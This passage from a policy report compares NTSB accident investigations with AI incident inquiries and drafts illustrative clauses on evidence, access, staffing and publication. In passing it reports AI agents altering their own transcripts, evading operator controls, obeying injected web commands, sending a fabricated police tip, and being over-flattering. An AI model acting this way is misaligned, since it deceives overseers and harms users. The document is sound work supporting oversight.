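In effect, information could now flow only from Boeing to the Board. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details of the unauthorised releases to the Justice Department's fraud division. The department was already investigating Boeing in connection with an agreement that had let the company avoid prosecution over its dealings with the FAA before two fatal 737 MAX crashes. The referral was potentially the most expensive part of the sanction for Boeing. The company said it had meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident and "deeply regret[ted]" some of its comments, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential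 Information*.

The case also showed that the Board had limited means of punishing Boeing. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* reported that the Board couldn't fine Boeing and may have kept the company as a party because the Board needed its employees' expertise. Part 831 does allow civil penalties for certain violations, but the maximum in the 2022 edition was $1,850, a negligible sum for Boeing. The Board could exclude Boeing from some of the work, but it probably couldn't have understood the aircraft as well without Boeing's engineers.

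### RAND's study of the conflict of interest

In the late 1990s the Board's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Salon (1999) attributed the decision to concern about potential conflicts of interest, since the companies that supplied key information could later be defendants in court. RAND put more emphasis on several recent crashes that had stretched the Board's resources as a reason for the study.

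RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) assessed how the Board investigated major accidents. RAND called it the most comprehensive examination of the agency in its 30-year history. In a companion volume with the same title, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation's integrity or make people doubt it.

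They were also worried about the Board itself. Its staff lacked training, equipment and facilities, and the agency managed information poorly. Salon had reported interim findings of 52-hour working weeks. These problems make the conflict of interest more dangerous, because an overworked investigator is more likely to accept a company engineer's explanation without checking it. The US institute has a small budget and would face the same risk.

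RAND recommended strengthening the party process, modernising investigative methods and managing staff and resources better. It also suggested letting people outside the investigation, such as accident victims making claims, ask the Board to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. The Board could then learn about documents a party had failed to hand over.

The Board's heavy reliance on experts with a vested interest remained an issue after the study. In 2007, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* listed it as a matter Congress might examine, along with industry lobbying over the wording of findings. The paper mentioned laboratories and universities as other possible sources of expertise.

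In *Investigation Procedures* (2014), the NTSB proposed rewriting part 831 and asked for comments on revising the party agreement. The final version, in 2017, kept the party system but added the limits on witnesses' representatives and the preference for company staff with no direct part in the accident. Both additions address the conflict of interest, although it would be hard to trace them to RAND after so long.

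### Why the manufacturer is in the room

The usual defence of company participation, given in NTSB (2024) guidance, is that parties supply expertise the Board may lack. The Board's few hundred staff can't know every airliner, locomotive and pipeline as well as the people who built them. After the door plug accident, Boeing's staff were best placed to explain how the factory should have fitted the panel and which records the work should have produced.

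According to Salon, defenders also argue that every party has a conflict of interest, so the parties check one another and the findings are eventually balanced. In the engine case, the airline would be quick to point out a manufacturing defect, and the engine maker would look just as hard for poor maintenance. The argument is weaker if the same finding would hurt every party, such as one that grounded a whole fleet. Rivalry between the parties also doesn't help if only one company has the relevant document. Critics told Salon that the Board didn't press companies hard enough to disclose information that could implicate them.

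The expertise argument applies only partly to AI. A developer's engineers know how its training and logging systems work, and outsiders would lose weeks without their help. But those engineers may not know why a model behaved as it did, and work by METR and the UK institute suggests that outsiders can be about as good at finding out. An AI investigator would therefore depend on the company more for records and explanations of its systems than for analysis of the model's behaviour.

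### What carries over to AI

Several of the Board's terms could work in an AI investigation. Company engineers could take direction from the institute during fact-finding and leave the conclusions to its staff. The institute could keep lawyers off the technical team, and the company could share the findings of its internal review. These terms mostly govern how people work together, so the two sides could adopt many of them in a signed agreement without a new law.

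AI developers would have much weaker incentives to honour the agreement than aircraft manufacturers do. The Board takes custody of the wreckage and decides who may see it, so manufacturers have to work with the Board to learn about their own accidents. An AI failure leaves nothing comparable for public authorities to collect. If the UK institute had punished OpenAI by cutting off its access to the investigation, OpenAI would still have had its transcripts and might have stopped sharing them with the institute.

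Party status would be worth more in an incident that involved several companies. After the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic, Cursor and Railway each had reason to want the others' records. An institute that could bring all three into an investigation could offer each company access to those records, and withdraw it from a company that broke the rules.

Aviation investigators also start with better records. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and section 830.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all its documents about the accident until the Board takes custody of them or releases them. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to record about an agent's run and how long to keep it. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, whereas a flight recorder is separate from the pilots it records.

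A developer can change or withdraw a failed model within hours. That may be right for users, but it can leave investigators with a repaired version or none, as METR found when OpenAI locked away its internal model. But a developer can also keep an exact copy and let investigators run it hundreds of times. Nobody can repeat a crash with the same aircraft, so AI investigators could learn more from a preserved model than the Board can from wreckage.

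The two AI institutes' lack of subpoena power is harder to overcome. The Board could restrict Boeing's participation because it could still compel Boeing's witnesses to appear. If a developer released misleading information during an inquiry, an institute could remove the developer's staff from the team, but it would then depend on the same company's goodwill for the remaining evidence.

An agreement also can't reproduce the protection in section 1154(b). A developer and an institute can promise not to use a report against each other, but they can't stop an injured customer from offering it as evidence. Only legislation could give AI incident reports the same protection as the Board's reports. Without that protection, a developer's lawyers would have a stronger reason to resist a clear finding of cause.

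Aviation also has an international arrangement, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, under which the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. If the aircraft is American-made, the Board takes part as the US representative and can appoint technical advisers, who work under its supervision. This gives British investigators of a Boeing crash an established route to American expertise. If an American AI model caused harm in Britain, the UK institute would have to ask the developer for help, and the White House might object.

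## Clauses on triggers, evidence and company staff

No published agreement between an institute and a frontier developer contains a crisis clause, a term agreed in advance that takes effect only when a defined incident occurs. Published proposals cover part of what such clauses would need, but most are for new laws or a company's own procedures. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs LawAI's work on US policy, calls in a blog post there for mandatory reporting and a government power to investigate, because voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". An agreement is weaker than the law he wants, but two parties can sign one without waiting for a legislature.

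An American agreement would have a lot to settle because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided how companies should report one, how long an investigation should take, or who should run it.

The sample clauses and figures in this section are illustrative. The clauses would oblige a company to act only if they were included in a binding contract, not a memorandum of understanding.

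### What counts as an incident, and who declares it

On 16 October 2026, the US standards laboratory NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, published a definition of an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a list of ten voluntary practices. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) In such an incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders as examples. It adds that the agencies defined a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

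The definition fits the Hugging Face attack well but deployed products less well. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it by wiping a firm's records, the agencies treat the action as instructed and therefore not as a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The hypothetical pharmacy model might also fall outside the definition, as it might fall outside the state laws. A trigger based on "loss of control" could be narrower still. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for failures of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic consequences".

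A clause for deployed models would therefore need to cover harm as well as disobedience:

> *Trigger.* An incident is an event in which someone has reasonable grounds to suspect that one of the company's models (a) contributed to a death, a serious injury or losses to others of more than £1 million; (b) entered a system, or took or altered data, without permission; or (c) evaded its operator's controls or monitoring. The clause covers models on sale, in testing or in use only inside the company. It applies even if an outsider tricked the model.

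The words "grounds to suspect" address a problem that Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws. A company may have to investigate before it knows whether its model deceived anyone, but those laws don't require it to report until the deception is established. Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. A regulator that can issue detailed rules could apply that test, but in a contract it would cause disputes, because a developer could always claim that a failure hadn't surprised it.

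The clause covers internal models because, as Arnold and Llerena also argue, developers are likely to use their most capable models themselves first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get.

> *Declaration.* The company or the institute's director may declare an incident in writing, with reasons. The declaration takes effect immediately. It lapses after 14 days unless the institute confirms it after seeing evidence.

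If the company alone could declare an incident, an engineer who misjudged an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, could prevent an investigation. But if the institute can declare incidents too, a government might use declarations to harass a developer it is in a dispute with. The time limit and the written reasons offer some protection.

The biggest difficulty is the number of incidents. A popular agent may carry out millions of tasks a day, and some will go wrong. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour in training and evaluation alone, according to a count in TechRadar. The article's author thinks the true number is probably over 80. An office as small as the US institute couldn't investigate every incident. The duties to give notice and preserve evidence could apply to all incidents, and the duties to provide access and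 staff only to those the institute declares serious.

### Notice, and a duty to search

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, though only for the most extreme threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first where a detailed one would interfere with the repair, and a thorough report later. A clause could combine the two ideas:

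> *Notice.* The company will telephone the institute's duty officer within 24 hours of any employee having reason to suspect an incident. It will state the model and version, the assigned task, the limit the model crossed, the known effects and the steps taken to stop it. It will send a fuller report within 7 days and correct any errors as it finds them.

The first call covers information similar to the incident report fields proposed in *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. With a duty officer's number, a developer would not have to email a public address, as OpenAI did in Australia.

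The deadline runs from when an employee suspects an incident, so a company can't delay it by waiting for its lawyers to confirm the facts. The rule is strict, because a support worker may not realise that a complaint is a sign of a larger problem. The company would have to train its staff, and the institute would have to accept false alarms.

A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the company takes months to notice the incident. According to TechRadar, 72 days passed before Anthropic detected that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. The agencies' practices include checking whether similar agents took part in an incident or had the same failure of control. An agreement could turn that advice into an obligation:

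> *Search.* After a serious incident, the company will check other runs of the same model, and of closely related models, over the previous 90 days. It will report the results within 30 days.

A search could be very expensive, as OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs was. The two sides would need to agree on how thorough a search must be. They might let the company check a random sample first and widen the search only if it finds something.

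### Freezing the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to collect the most perishable evidence first. The table adapts this order of collection and adds alerts and staff messages, which investigators would need in order to judge the company's decisions.

| Evidence, most perishable first | What it could show | How investigators could lose it |
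|---|---|---|
| The full text in front of the model when it acted | What the model was responding to | It disappears within moments unless the system records it |
| Transcripts, including reasoning and blocked actions | What the agent did and tried to do | Scheduled deletion |
| Monitoring alerts and staff messages | What the company noticed, and who decided what | Scheduled deletion |
| Documents the agent consulted | Whether false or malicious information misled it | Ordinary editing |
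| Configuration, such as standing instructions, filters and surrounding software | Whether the fault lay in the model or the product around it | The next update |
| Weights, and checkpoints saved during training | Whether the model still fails, and when in training the fault appeared | Overwriting or withdrawal |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. They recommend that other developers similarly keep complete logs for a set period and extend that period when an investigation requires it. The October practices list much of the technical evidence, including weights, checkpoints, network logs and rejected tool calls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also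 cover the environments in which a company deploys its models.

> *Preservation.* Once it suspects an incident, the company will stop deleting related transcripts, blocked actions, monitoring alerts, configuration records and staff messages. Before it retrains, changes or withdraws the model, it will save an exact copy of the weights and relevant checkpoints. It may stop or restrict the model at any time. It will keep the evidence for 12 months, or until the institute releases it.

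The freeze on retraining applies only to the saved copy, because a total ban would leave customers with a faulty model, or none, until the investigation ended. A repair can hide a fault instead of removing it. For incidents during training, the agencies recommend a recovery procedure that doesn't make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If investigators have the original version, they can compare it with the repaired one to find out whether the repair removed the tendency to misbehave or only its usual signs.

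They would also need to know that the copy is genuine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers can update a model silently, and that outsiders have no good way to verify which version they are using. A company could give the institute a cryptographic hash of each model's weights on the day of release. The institute could later check the saved copy against that hash.

Privacy makes this clause hard to write. Keeping every customer's conversations for a year because of one damaged database would be excessive, so the freeze should cover only the affected model version, feature and dates. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile preservation with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. Some records won't exist, because, as Ezell and colleagues mention, OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. They suggest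 strict rules on who qualifies. A developer could refuse such agreements for agents that move money or alter medical records, though some customers who use those agents have the best reasons to want them.

### Five steps of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and instructions but can't look inside the model. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned its training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and has to guess at the cause by testing the system or building a substitute for it, so it can have much less confidence in its conclusions than the firm or the developer.

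An access clause would move an institute from the regulator's position towards the developer's. The steps in the table follow the list METR drew up before its inquiry at OpenAI.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read transcripts | What the agent did, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down | Whether those were its real reasons |
| 2. Run the preserved model | How often the failure recurs, and which conditions change the rate | Why the model has the tendency |
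| 3. Interview staff | What people knew and decided, and what the records mean | How the model works, beyond what staff understand |
| 4. Search training data | Whether training included or rewarded similar behaviour | Whether that material caused the failure |
| 5. Retrain without the suspected material | Whether the failure becomes rarer when it is missing | Whether other causes also contributed |

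Ezell and colleagues warn that, in the first step, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Investigators can check for a mismatch in the second step. For example, if an agent wrote that it deleted a file because the file was empty, investigators can put text in the file and see whether the agent still deletes it.

Investigators would have to repeat a test many times, because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem. If a failure occurs independently in one run in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 runs and 95 per cent for 300. Investigators would probably miss such a failure if the agreement promised access to the model but only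 enough computing power for 50 runs.

The last two steps are harder because a fault may have several causes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues write that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that changes had looked beneficial separately but combined badly. If investigators suspect three changes, there are eight combinations of including or omitting them. The company already has the version with all three, and perhaps the one with none, but it would have to train the other six. It could save a lot of money by starting from a checkpoint made just before the suspected changes, which is another reason to preserve checkpoints.

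> *Access.* After the institute declares an incident serious, its investigators may read any transcripts they choose within 24 hours, run the preserved model within 48 hours and interview staff within 72 hours. The company will supply enough computing power for 5,000 runs. It will search its training data within 10 days of a written request explaining which questions the earlier steps did not answer. It will retrain the model without specified material if an expert whom both sides named in advance finds the experiment necessary and its cost reasonable.

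Developers will worry most about theft of the weights and about trade secrets in the training data. Both the weights and the data can stay at the company. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or a purpose-built connection with technical support, and they accept that only some incidents would be serious enough to justify such access. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* also recommends giving a government agency some access to a model's internals, to speed up the agency's work on the model's outward behaviour.

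Security measures still take time, and a company could use them as an excuse for delay. The institute and the developer could reduce that risk by setting up the connection beforehand and testing it once a year on an invented incident.

### Personal data and other companies' records

The two sides could sign a data sharing agreement beforehand, so that the requirement in Google DeepMind's UK memorandum would not delay an investigation:

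> *Data sharing.* The institute may use personal data from an incident only to investigate that incident. Investigators will read redacted transcripts first and may see a full transcript if they record why they need it. They will work on the company's servers where possible. The institute will delete any copies within 90 days of closing the case, unless the law requires it to keep them.

Reading redacted transcripts first fits advice from Ezell and colleagues, who would put redacted logs in the initial report and keep fuller ones for investigators. PySyft, software for analysing data without handing it over, could reduce the number of full transcripts investigators need.

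Developers often store data on behalf of the businesses that use their models. Under UK data protection law, a developer may generally use that data only as the business instructs. A developer could therefore sign this clause with the institute and still have no right to show investigators, for example, a dentist's patient records. It would have to put permission for incident investigations into its customer contracts.

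Other companies may hold part of the evidence, as Cursor and Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. In the meantime, a developer could require companies that build products on its models to preserve their records after an incident and share them with the institute. Large customers might refuse, and small ones might have no records to preserve.

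### A roster of company engineers

Published proposals on AI incidents contain much more about records than about the staff who can explain them. The following terms are illustrative and are partly based on the NTSB's rules for parties to its investigations.

> *Roster.* The company will name an engineer and a deputy for each of six subjects: training, safeguards, the product's software, monitoring, customer support and records. In a serious incident, one person for each subject will give the institute up to 6 hours a day for 3 days, then up to 10 hours a week for 8 weeks. They will take direction from the institute's lead investigator. The company may recall someone only after the deputy has taken over.

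The roster would require at most 588 hours of work, 108 of them in the first three days. A developer would find those 108 hours the hardest to spare, because it would need the same engineers to repair the product. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* notes that OpenAI described delays to its research and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work after the Hugging Face attack. The limit on hours would make it harder for a company to claim it was too busy to help. The deputies would let the company keep its best engineer on the repair. The company would also have to update the roster every few months, since the institute can't question an engineer who now works for a competitor.

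> *Facts and causes.* Roster staff will explain systems and records and carry out searches the institute has specified. They will not draft or approve findings. The company may send the institute its own written view of the cause.

This separation is harder to maintain in an AI case than it sounds. Suppose the institute asks for every transcript in which an agent removed data. A company engineer searches for the command "delete" and misses hundreds of cases in which the agent used "drop", a different database command. The engineer meant only to gather facts, but the choice of search term influenced the conclusion. The institute's staff should write the searches themselves, or at least check and record them.

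> *Exclusion.* Nobody may serve on the roster if their own decisions are in question. The institute will decide who must step aside and may interview them as witnesses.

In a small team, the person who approved a risky release may also be the only one who understands the system. With a safety team as small as Grok's was in 2025, the rule could exclude everyone. The institute would then have to learn about the system from witnesses, check their explanations against the logs, and run important searches itself.

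### Protection for staff who speak candidly

An engineer who tells investigators that managers ignored a warning is taking a risk. The engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the managers decide on pay and promotion.

> *Candour.* The company will not punish or disadvantage anyone for making an honest statement to the institute. It will not use a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone from answering the institute's questions. A witness may bring a personal adviser, but no manager or company lawyer may attend. Employees may enforce this clause themselves.

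The last sentence matters because the employee isn't a party to the agreement. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone outside a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. Without that sentence, the employee might have to rely on the institute to sue for them, and the institute would be reluctant to do so while it still needed the company's help.

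The clause would protect people from punishment for what they tell investigators, but not for what they did. If an engineer admits to closing an alert without reading it, the company could still discipline them based on the alert log. Nervous witnesses would be hard to persuade that the company will respect this distinction.

The two sides also can't promise to keep an interview from a court. National Law Review points out that the October practices don't deal with legal privilege, and advises companies to preserve it by having a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate. In American law, privilege generally covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the engineer would have to answer a proper question in court about the alert either way. But a frank interview with a government institute would create a second record that plaintiffs might obtain, so the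 company's lawyers would probably want the engineer to talk only to them. The institute should warn witnesses about this before an interview, even though some will say less as a result.

### An invented case: the first 72 hours

In this example, all the details and figures are invented. A developer sells a coding agent that small firms use to tidy up their databases. Since the developer updated the agent's model 28 days ago, the agent has sometimes merged the records of two people with the same surname and address, such as a father and son at the same dental practice, and reported the job as a success. At hour 0, a support worker notices that three complaints describe the same fault. The developer normally deletes transcripts after 30 days. In both versions of the example, the developer is cautious rather than dishonest.

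| Hour | Without the clauses | With the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The support worker tells the engineers. Routine deletion continues. | The same message starts the notice period and the freeze. The company stops the agent from changing live databases and copies the model and its configuration. |
| 8 | Engineers replace the faulty version and keep no exact copy of its configuration. | Engineers release the same repair. The old version stays in storage. |
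| 12 | Lawyers tell staff to discuss the fault only through them. | The company telephones the institute, which declares a serious incident. |
| 30 | The institute learns of the fault from a dentist's post online. | Investigators start reading transcripts of 31 known failures and 200 jobs that they picked at random. |
| 48 | The first transcripts from after the update reach the 30-day limit. The company offers the institute a call the following week. | Investigators start running the preserved model. |
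| 72 | The institute has customers' screenshots and its own tests of the repaired agent. | The institute has estimates of the scale of the damage and the effect of the update. |

Without the clauses, the institute buys an ordinary subscription, runs the agent 300 times and sees no wrongly merged records. The repair may have worked, or the fault may be rare, since 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent. The institute can't test the old version for comparison.

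With the clauses, the random sample produces the most urgent finding. In 4 of the 200 jobs, the agent merged different people's records without any customer noticing. The agent has done 60,000 such jobs since the update, so the best estimate is 1,200 damaged databases, whereas the company knew of 40. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 300 to 3,000. The company can now warn every customer who ran such a job, before more patients receive someone else's test results.

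The investigators use an open-weight model to help read the transcripts, since the October practices recommend cross-checking facts with models from outside the family that failed. In 26 of the 31 known failures, the agent wrote that a matching surname and address proved two records were duplicates, but it never compared the dates of birth.

The investigators then build a practice database full of relatives who live together. The preserved version merges different people's records in 24 of 200 runs, and the version from before the update does so in 3 of 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When they add an instruction to compare dates of birth, the preserved version fails in only 2 of 200 runs. The developer's repair added the same instruction to the agent's standard settings, so customers who have replaced those settings with their own may still have the fault.

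At hour 60, the investigators find in the preserved alerts that a monitor flagged unusual merges 11 days before the first complaint. The engineer who closed the alert is the roster's monitoring specialist, so the engineer steps aside and the deputy takes over. The institute arranges an interview for hour 80, within the agreed deadline.

The clauses have not produced transcripts for nine of the 40 known victims, because their agreements meant the developer stored none of their data. The comparison also depends on how the developer would have behaved anyway. A more open company might have called the institute on the first day without any clause, while a hostile one might have spent the 72 hours disputing the declaration.

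By hour 72, the investigators have good evidence that the update made the fault more common, but they don't know why. They suspect that training rewarded the model for producing smaller, tidier databases, whether or not it had removed the right records. To find out, they ask the company in writing to search the training data for such tasks within 10 days.

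## Clauses on publication, independence and refusal

By the third day of the invented case, the investigators know that a coding agent has probably damaged about 1,200 databases. The clauses on evidence and staff made that finding possible, but they don't settle what the institute may tell the public or what happens if the company stops cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating similar points with outside evaluators, and the results give some idea of what developers will accept.

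### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Embedded evaluators study how a company builds and tests its models. They aren't accident investigators, but outsiders who already knew the company's records would be helpful after a failure.

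Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control because findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

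Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would struggle to meet.

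By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called this the best news he had seen all week, while Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell is right that there is too much material for six people, but researchers with an employee's access can at least look for records that nobody thought to offer them.

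OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, announced on 16 November. The table is based mainly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly undermine their developer's control | OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
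| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | One training run |
| Transluce | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

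This is more access than either government institute's published agreements promise, but less than Altman pledged. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

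Two of the limits would be serious in an incident investigation. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so under Transluce's terms METR could not have published most of its findings. The other limit is on access to staff messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. If a manager decided to ignore an alert, those messages might be the only record of that decision. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

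Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an OpenAI engineer who has followed the dispute would probably want written protection before speaking to an investigator.

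### Publishing a notice, then a report

The model clauses that follow are illustrative, like the earlier ones on evidence and staff.

> *Early notice.* Within 5 days of declaring an incident serious, the institute will publish the date, the model and version, the known effects and any steps users should take. It will not name a cause. The company will have 24 hours to correct factual errors.

In the invented case, the notice could tell dentists to check the records of patients who share a surname and address, weeks before anyone understood the fault. A developer would find it hard to object in principle, since OpenAI adopted a framework in September for disclosing its agents' misbehaviour before it has finished investigating. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company disclosed six incidents along with the framework, including one from October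 2025. However, OpenAI's own safety leaders decide under the framework whether an event needs further investigation.

> *Review.* The company will have 15 days to comment on a draft report and 5 days to comment on a revised one. If it doesn't reply in time, the institute may publish. For up to 30 more days, the institute will hold back details that would help someone exploit an unrepaired weakness.

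The last sentence meets a reasonable industry demand. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If a report explained how to make an agent leak medical records while thousands of firms still used that version, publication could do more damage than the original fault. But some faults take years to repair, so without a time limit a developer could block a report indefinitely. Fifteen days is generous, since OpenAI returned each set of comments on METR's drafts within five.

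> *Redaction.* The company may ask the institute to remove only trade secrets, personal data, legally privileged material, and details that would help someone repeat the harm. It may not ask the institute to remove a finding on the grounds that it is embarrassing or could be used in a lawsuit. The institute may always describe the cause in general terms.

OpenAI has already accepted part of this. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Trade secrets will still cause arguments, so the clause lets the institute describe the cause in general terms. In the earlier example of a safety filter that read only the first 2,000 words of each message, the institute could report that the filter didn't read whole messages without giving the exact limit.

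> *Log and disputes.* The institute will publish a list of all deletions, with the ground for each and its effect on the conclusions. A neutral person, named in advance, will settle disagreements within 7 days after reading the full text. If that person does not decide in time, the institute may publish without the disputed passage and mark the gap.

The log for the invented case might look like this:

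| Deleted passage | Ground | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences on how training scored database tasks | Trade secret | Readers can't check the finding that training rewarded smaller databases |
| The name of a dental practice | Personal data | None |
| An instruction that reliably triggers the fault | Could help someone repeat the harm | None; the institute will restore it after 30 days |

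A retired judge with a technical adviser could settle the disputes. Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a useful safeguard because it is meant to be independent of management and will receive the unredacted report. But it is still part of the organisation under review, so neither a government nor the public would have much reason to accept it as neutral.

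> *Refusals.* The institute may state publicly, at any time and without the company's consent, what it asked for, when it asked and whether it received it.

The right to report a developer's refusals is probably the easiest of these terms to get. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as the post disclosed (METR, 2026).

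Even a short statement about missing access can change how readers judge a safety claim. OpenAI said outside tests had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked the serious attacks found earlier. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the UK institute had been unable to verify that final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word for the claim.

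These clauses restrain the company, but a government can also block reports, as the White House did when it halted those of the US institute. A promise to the developer that officials won't interfere would achieve little, because a developer has no reason to sue when officials suppress a report that criticises it. The responsible minister or secretary should instead make that promise publicly, to the legislature.

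### Keeping the inquiry independent

> *Control.* The institute will decide which events, models and dates to examine, and may widen the inquiry as evidence emerges. It alone will write the conclusions. The company may publish a response alongside them.

An institute with this power could have widened the dates of an inquiry like METR's once the Medicare breach came to light. A developer will worry that an inquiry into one failure could become an inspection of the whole company. The terms could require the institute to explain each extension in writing, and allow the company to ask the neutral person to reject any extension unrelated to the incident.

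> *No exit or retaliation.* Once an incident is declared, the company may not end or suspend this agreement until the final report or until 12 months have passed, whichever comes first. It will not reduce the institute's access to any present or future model because of an inquiry or its findings.

The first sentence would stop a developer from leaving on 30 days' notice, as the company in the pharmacy example did. The second addresses less visible pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that METR had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies it assessed. METR stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting under the report pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and argued that METR had avoided unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

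Outside researchers face a more direct version of the same threat. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) examined seven developers and found that none gave these researchers comprehensive protection from lawsuits and account suspensions. Some researchers risked losing their accounts for work done in good faith. The brief recommends a "technical safe harbor", in which developers promise not to restrict vetted researchers' accounts and independent reviewers separate genuine research from misuse.

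An institute has the same need, but retaliation against it is harder to prove because a company that resents a report can say that its next model is late or too sensitive to share. The agreement could therefore require the company to show the neutral person another reason if access shrinks within a year of a critical report. A legal order from the company's own government should count as a reason, but an informal request, like the one the White House made about new models and the UK institute, should not.

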